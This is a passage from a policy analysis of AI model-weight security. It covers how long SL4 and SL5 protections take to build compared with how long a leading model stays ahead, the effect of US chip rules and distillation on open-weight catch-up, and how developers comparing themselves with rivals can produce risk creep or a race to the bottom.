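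A company can own a strong model and still lack the chips to offer it widely. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). But serving the public takes far more chips than a small team of hackers needs, and the Firefox attacks cost only about $1,000 each in computing. A shortage of chips limits what a thief can do in AI research much more than in hacking.

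The limit also loosens with time. RAND reports that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who used a stolen model to find more such efficiency gains would ease its own shortage of computing power.

### Building security takes longer than the lead lasts

The measured lags run from two to ten months, but RAND wrote in 2024 that some of the work for the highest security levels may take years, and later estimates agree. Nevo's proposal for a national programme, published by IFP, sets out two to three years of work, with tens of billions of dollars for full-scale secure data centres. Nevo writes that if national security depended on stopping hostile states tomorrow, the United States would still be years away from being able to do it.

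Hardware is one of the slowest parts of security to improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years, and that new chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time to replace enough of the old ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also predicts that securing hardware supply chains and facilities will take years. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, suggests that SL5 could need five years of research and development.

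The most detailed plan is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the task force that Thiergart helps to lead. The task force aims to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company that had done the groundwork could then reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Activate SL5 after years of groundwork (a goal) | Up to 6 months |
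| Add secure enclosures to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years |
| Carry out Nevo's national programme | 2–3 years |
| Design and install new secure chips | 2–5 years |
| Research and develop SL5, in the forum post's estimate | 5 years |

Even the six-month goal is too slow for a company that waits until its model is finished to start securing it. With a seven-month lead, protection would be in place for only the last month and would prevent at most (1/7)², or about 2%, of the expected harm from theft.

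These estimates mostly concern SL5, and there appears to be no comparable published figure for SL4. Progress so far gives no sign that a company can gain a level in a few months. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported assessments that still put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below, although the two estimates may not use the same standard.

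A developer therefore has to start building security based on a forecast of its lead. If building takes three years and the company finishes a model every four months, it has to decide nine models ahead. It can't predict the ninth model's exact lead, but it may have a fair idea of whether the company will still be near the front. That is enough to decide whether to build, and a company that expects to remain a follower can reasonably decide not to.

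RAND normally recommends completing one security level before starting the next. But it advises organisations that need several levels within a few years to identify the slow measures from the higher levels and begin them early. Thiergart and colleagues warn, for example, that a company has to approach chip makers while they are still designing the hardware, because it can't influence the designs afterwards.

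Nevo also proposes building small secure facilities in advance for models that turn out, after training, to need more protection than expected. These facilities could run models but not train large new ones. A company could move its weights there much faster than it could build a new facility, though an intruder might already have copied the weights during training.

### Which controls can follow the lead

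Once a company has built the expensive parts of its security, it can loosen some restrictions for a model that has lost its lead and tighten them for the next one, so building early doesn't commit it to running every control at full strength forever. How safely it can do this depends on what happens while a restriction is off.

| Control | Gain from relaxing it | Difficulty of restoring it |
|---|---|---|
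| Limit on how fast data leaves the weight store | Faster research | Low, if the hardware stays in place |
| Two-person approval for work on the weights | Less waiting | Low |
| Ban on untested code near the weights | Much faster experiments | Moderate: earlier code may have left something behind |
| Short list of people who can read the weights | Easier collaboration | Moderate: the company can end access but may miss copies |
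| Network with no outside connection | Much greater convenience | High: any connected machine may now hide an intruder |
| Vetted staff and suppliers | Quicker hiring and buying | High: the company has to check everyone again |
| Shielded buildings and secure chips | Little, once they are paid for | Very high if the company gave them up |

The security measures that slow daily work are the easiest to relax. Raising a data limit for an old model takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Giving up a shielded building would do little to speed up daily work and could take years to undo.

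Network isolation is difficult to relax safely. Connecting an isolated network would make researchers' work much easier, but a state intruder who got in while the company was relaxing protection for an old model could still be there when the next leading model arrived. Moving older models to a separate, ordinary network avoids this.

SL5 also affects how a company trains a model. In the task force's draft, the systems that hold the weights must sit in a single building, and data transfers too large for the permitted connection must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that these rules may make it impractical to spread training across several sites, as companies often do. A company could hardly adopt such a design halfway through a training run.

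### What could change the lag

Anyone making a plan that will take years to carry out needs to estimate how long leads will last by the time it is finished. The largest recent change is a US rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese developers had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible, said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

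The rule may already be slowing open-weight releases. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, summarises a Reuters report based on sources familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot, which prefers to rent its computing power abroad, expects the gap between its major models to double from the usual six months, and Kimi K4 may not arrive until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now need until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A crackdown on training models on closed models' outputs is also contributing to the delays, according to the report.

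If a developer goes from releasing a model every six months to every twelve, the average wait for its next one rises from three months to six. That would add about three months to the average lag if no other open-weight developer filled in between releases. Others might offset part of the increase. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was about six months behind closed models on Raschka's index in December, and DeepSeek's releases have made up much of the lag before. The Reuters account is also a forecast from unnamed sources, made only a week after the rule took effect.

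A lasting slowdown would have a larger effect. If downloadable models in the example gained 1 point a month instead of 2, the company's 14-point lead would last fourteen months and its expected harm from theft would quadruple. The lead would also grow with each new model, because the company would still be gaining 2 points a month. Fourteen months is still shorter than most of the build times, so the company would have to start just as early.

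Slower open-weight releases would also make theft more tempting for a state short of chips, because it would have to wait longer for a model it could download. American policy could therefore make the weights of American models more attractive targets while reducing some of the harm from a theft.

Open-weight developers could lengthen the lag by publishing less. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model's safety and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks adds little to a lag of several months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

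China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot went further in October by deliberately limiting its upgraded Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If other developers do the same, open-weight models could keep pace in general ability while falling further behind in hacking. A company that based its security on an index of overall ability would then relax it too early. If developers stopped publishing their best weights, the open-weight baseline would stop rising, and under a rule like the EU's exemption, the duty to protect a newer closed model might never lapse.

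## What happens when every developer compares itself with the others

Each time open-weight developers publish or hold back a model, they change what closed developers have to protect. Closed developers also affect one another if each sets its security by comparing itself with its rivals. Risk may rise only a little if one company relaxes its protection, but much more if five do.

### Two ways for standards to fall

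Williams and colleagues describe a fast decline and a slow one. In the fast one, a "race to the bottom", the least responsible developer cuts its protection, and its competitors point to it and cut theirs to the same level to avoid a disadvantage.

Suppose five companies have equally capable closed models, and each has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If one company then cuts its security and its own chance rises to 15%, the chance of at least one theft rises to 31%. If the other four do the same, it reaches 56%, so the four followers together add about three times as much risk as the first company did.

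In the slow version, nobody does anything reckless. Each company accepts a small increase over the existing level of risk, and the next company measures from the new level. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this "risk creep". If each of the five companies allows 10% more risk than the last one did, their chances of theft are:

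| Company | Calculation | Chance of theft per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | | 5.0% |
| First | 5% × 1.1 | 5.5% |
| Second | 5% × 1.1² | 6.1% |
| Third | 5% × 1.1³ | 6.7% |
| Fourth | 5% × 1.1⁴ | 7.3% |
| Fifth | 5% × 1.1⁵ | 8.1% |

The fifth company's risk is 61% above the original 5%, although no company approved an increase of more than 10%. If the first company now compares itself with the fifth and all five repeat the process, the fifth company's risk reaches 13%, and the chance of at least one theft rises to 44%. If they had all measured from the original 5%, each could have used the 10% allowance only once, and the chance of at least one theft would have stopped at 25%.

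No developer appears to have publicly cited a competitor's conduct as a reason to lower its weight security, so both versions are still predictions. The slow version would be harder to spot. Williams and colleagues consider it plausible, especially if no regulator or other body is adding up the total.

### The baseline depends on other people's security

Developers' own security helps to determine the baseline against which they compare their models, although they take that baseline as given when they make the comparison.

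Leaks are the simplest case. In the invented example used earlier, the best downloadable model scores 146 and downloadable models gain 2 points a month. Suppose someone steals a company's 160-point model and posts it online. The open-weight baseline rises in one day by as much as it normally would in seven months. A second company, with a 162-point model, sees its lead fall from eight months to one. A third company, with a 158-point model, has no lead left, and on a literal reading of the EU's exemption it may stop protecting its weights.

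The third company's decision may be reasonable, since a thief can now download a better model. But the rule creates bad incentives before the leak. The first company's security also protected the other two companies' leads, and the first company had little reason to count that benefit when it set its budget. A company that would save money if a rival's model leaked also has less reason to warn that rival about an attacker.

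Distillation, as the term is now loosely used, means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires only access to the stronger model's service, so even perfect weight security would not prevent it. Anthropic's security standard for its less dangerous models covered distillation attacks until October 2024, when the company dropped that commitment because those models had not reached potentially harmful capability thresholds. Under a rule that compares models with downloadable ones, a company could lose the duty to guard a model because its own customers had used that model to train an open-weight competitor.

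A developer can also raise the baseline by publishing a model it built honestly. On Raschka's index, for example, Claude Fable 5 has scored below a downloadable model since the Beijing company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. If overall scores decide whether the EU's exemption applies, Moonshot's business decision may have ended the Code's weight-security duties for an American company's model. A hostile state could publish its second-best model to get foreign companies to relax the protection of theirs.

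Few companies can raise the baseline this way, and they change their minds about whether to do so. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, before Meta began to back away from them. Baidu moved toward openness and published a model after DeepSeek's success with R1.

### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distilling American models in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February, named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic said the three had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Chinese laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios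 alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, as Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The accusers have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, used its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

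The July allegation, about Moonshot's Kimi K3, looks the weakest. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations. The dates don't fit well either, since Fable 5 came out in early June and Kimi K3 in July. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, considers that too short a time for Fable 5 to have had much influence.

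Anthropic's February figures are more specific, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, goes through them company by company. DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. Moonshot had 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million, which at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each would together come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Ai2 used 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of training its Olmo 3 model, so those two companies had enough to improve their models noticeably. Lambert still doubts that this was crucial, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

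In experiments, the benefit of training on another model's worked solutions varies widely with the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from three commercial models. The small model then scored 52 to 55% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 3% when trained only on questions and final answers. On a harder mathematics test, the same method raised its score from 11% to 12–16%. Llama-3.2-3B is about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3, so these results are a poor guide to what a leading developer would gain.

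Epoch AI has made the best attempt to estimate the overall effect of distillation. Many Chinese and open-weight developers have about a tenth of the computing power of the leading American companies. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets them reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less, and it calls the evidence patchy. Developers can also catch up by reconstructing published ideas, hiring researchers from rivals and inventing their own methods, though Epoch AI doubts that these close a tenfold gap either.

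Epoch AI doesn't convert its estimate into months. If the effective scale of training grows ninefold a year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, a threefold saving is worth roughly six months. Without distillation, the lag would probably grow by less than that, because developers would find substitutes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese developers could hire experts at home to write training data, and that they prefer distillation because it is far cheaper. They could also learn from other open-weight models.

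Distillation may be losing importance. The Zyphra researcher says its main use is to give a model a starting point, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning, where the model practises on tasks with checkable answers. A developer has to pay for that practice itself because the attempts must come from the model being trained. In February, Lambert thought that distillation probably explained "a large portion" of open-weight models' ability to keep up. After Kimi K3's release, he wrote that distillation's effect was shrinking and that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

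People also disagree about whether a distilled model can equal its teacher. A White House memorandum of 23 April said that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. If the memorandum were right, a distilled model would rarely end a duty like the EU's for its own teacher, because that duty lapses only when a downloadable model is better. A distilled model could still end the duty for another company's weaker closed model.

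If developers manage to block distillation, open-weight models will probably take longer to catch up, so each closed model will need protection for longer. Tighter control of customers' accounts therefore makes weight security more valuable.

### The argument against acting alone

Anthropic and Google defend comparative policies by arguing that weight security is a collective-action problem, meaning that everyone would benefit if all developers paid for it but each has reason not to pay alone. Google DeepMind (2025) used that term for security when it announced a revision of its framework. In the current framework, Google calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good", which fits its view that some protections work only if the whole field adopts them.

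The five-company example supports part of this. Suppose all five have a 15% chance of theft, and one company pays for security that cuts its own chance to 2%. The chance of at least one theft falls from 56% to 49%. If the other four have already made the same investment, the last company's investment cuts the chance of at least one theft from 22% to 10%.

| Other four companies' chance of theft | Total if the fifth stays at 15% | Total if the fifth moves to 2% | Reduction |
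|---|---|---|---|
| 15% each | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| 2% each | 22% | 10% | 12 points |

The same investment is worth almost twice as much when everyone else has made it too. If thieves respond to one company's better security by attacking the other four harder, acting alone achieves even less. But 7 points is still a real gain, and a company can't know that it isn't worth the cost without estimating the damage a theft would do.

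The example also assumes that the five models are equally capable. If one company's model is well ahead, a thief can't get the same capabilities from the other four, so securing it is valuable however well the others are secured. Anthropic's lead-based commitment follows this logic.

Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to add protection while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

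This argument has some force, since a company without a leading model has less influence over how others build theirs. But every company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument. If all five companies in the example reason this way, all five stay at 15%, and each is right that moving alone would have achieved little. Higher standards could make a company fall behind, but Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff and prepare a company for later regulation.

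Companies could solve the problem by promising to act if others do, provided they can check one another. Weight security is unusually hard to check, because much of it has to stay secret to work. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether the justifications are good enough. Where national regulators take that role, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom between them.

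Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, largely accept the collective-action argument but think it requires Anthropic to do more than it has. If only strong regulation can solve the problem, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for it. They also worry that other companies could cite Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as a reason to weaken their own commitments without copying its new reporting duties. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and many modelled theirs on it.

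Williams and Freund nevertheless judged the rewrite better than the alternatives, because they preferred an openly weaker commitment to one that Anthropic would not keep. Anthropic could have left its promise to pause in place, then either fallen behind by honoring it or relied on the exception for rivals' conduct. That exception would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

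### Testing the safeguards

Companies and researchers have proposed several safeguards that would let a developer respond to its competitors without setting off either kind of decline. The table applies them to the five companies, which all start with a 5% chance of theft. Each entry is the highest chance of theft that the safeguard would let another company reach.

| Safeguard | After one company falls to 15% | After a round of 10% increases |
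|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 8.1% |
| Stay more protective than the rival | Just under 15% | 5% |
| Public notice | 15%, openly | 8.1%, openly |
| Board approval | 15%, if boards agree | 8.1%, if boards agree |
| Compare only with downloadable models | 5%, until someone publishes a match | 5%, until someone publishes a match |
| Fixed baseline with a 10% allowance | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Minimum level set at today's protection | 5% | 5% |
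| At least as good as the best in use | 5% | 5% |

OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival and says this is to avoid a race to the bottom, but the promise works better against creep. A company can't take on 10% more risk than a rival while staying more protective than that rival, so the series of small increases never starts. The promise does less to prevent a sharp fall in protection, because once one reckless developer accepts a 15% risk, every other developer can accept 14.9% and still keep the promise.

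If every company publicly announces its security changes, an outsider can add up their effects, which nobody does in risk creep. But someone has to take on that work, and each announcement also gives the next company the evidence it needs to relax its own security. A detailed announcement would also help thieves choose which company to attack.

Anthropic's version adds a useful promise that the company will say when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. A company following that rule at the end of the second round would have to report its 13% chance of theft as well as its latest 10% increase.

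Legal liability might make companies more careful about what they announce. Williams and colleagues argue that a company that has recognised a risk, protected against it and then weakened the protection will struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. They compare AI developers to five asbestos mines that employed the same worker. Exposure at any two of the mines was enough to cause the disease, so each mine could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. A developer that fears such a ruling may keep its protection, or it may weaken it and say as little as possible about the change.

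A board can slow down a hasty decision and ask who benefits from it. But each board sees only its own company's step, and five careful boards could each approve a 10% step. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and a reviewer could look at the industry's total. Without such a request, outside review is compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on models that have passed the threshold for automated research. Google has even less outside scrutiny. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, finds the framework's governance section thin and its decisions dependent on internal judgement.

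If developers compare their models only with downloadable ones, a rival's weak security doesn't matter until its weights are public, and anyone can test a developer's claim that a public model matches its own. This removes the most direct way a race to the bottom could start among closed developers. However, one leak or release can free many companies from their security duties on the same day. A regulator could exclude leaked weights from the comparison so that no company gains from a rival's failure, but companies would then have to keep guarding models even though criminals could download better ones.

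A fixed historical baseline, such as the AI of 2023, ends creep because every company measures from the same point. The Frontier Model Forum objects that this baseline could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards, and that companies may not be able to sustain it without industry-wide standards. The Forum also objects that real threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

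A fixed baseline also doesn't prevent a race to the bottom if a company uses it only to decide which models are dangerous. Anthropic asks whether a model removes the need for scarce weapons experts, compared with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. The answer doesn't change when competitors improve, but how much protection a dangerous model gets is a separate decision. Google also judges danger against a fixed baseline, but allows weaker security when rivals have weaker security.

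Anthropic has unconditionally promised to keep at least its ASL-3 protections. A minimum like this stops both kinds of decline at a known point, but it doesn't rise as models improve. If stealing next year's model would do twice as much damage, the same 5% chance of theft would carry twice the expected harm. ASL-3 was also not designed to stop the most capable state attackers. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong protection that it could reduce, but under the 2026 policy it starts from a minimum that it may add to.

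A company can lower its own minimum by changing its policy, while a minimum set in law would be harder to lower. Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting the Trust, and in May 2025 the company narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 must stop. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones.

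European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French initials for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Like the AI companies' clauses, it compares a system with others, but it works in the opposite direction. If one of the five companies worsens to 15%, the requirement stays at 5% because the others still achieve that. If one improves to 3%, every new model has to match it.

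GAMAB would be harder to apply to weight security than to trains. An inspector would need to know how well the best-protected company guards its weights, and that company has good reason not to tell its competitors. GAMAB also sets a standard for each system without limiting the number of systems. If ten companies each have a 5% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 40%, compared with 23% for five companies.

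The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that developers commit to standards as strict as the current "ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to do the same. This would raise standards if the baseline meant the best protection in use, but would permit a race to the bottom if it meant the weakest. Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's much better safety measure is the closest existing company commitment to GAMAB, but it would not oblige Anthropic to match a rival's SL4 if doing so cost much more than the rival had paid.
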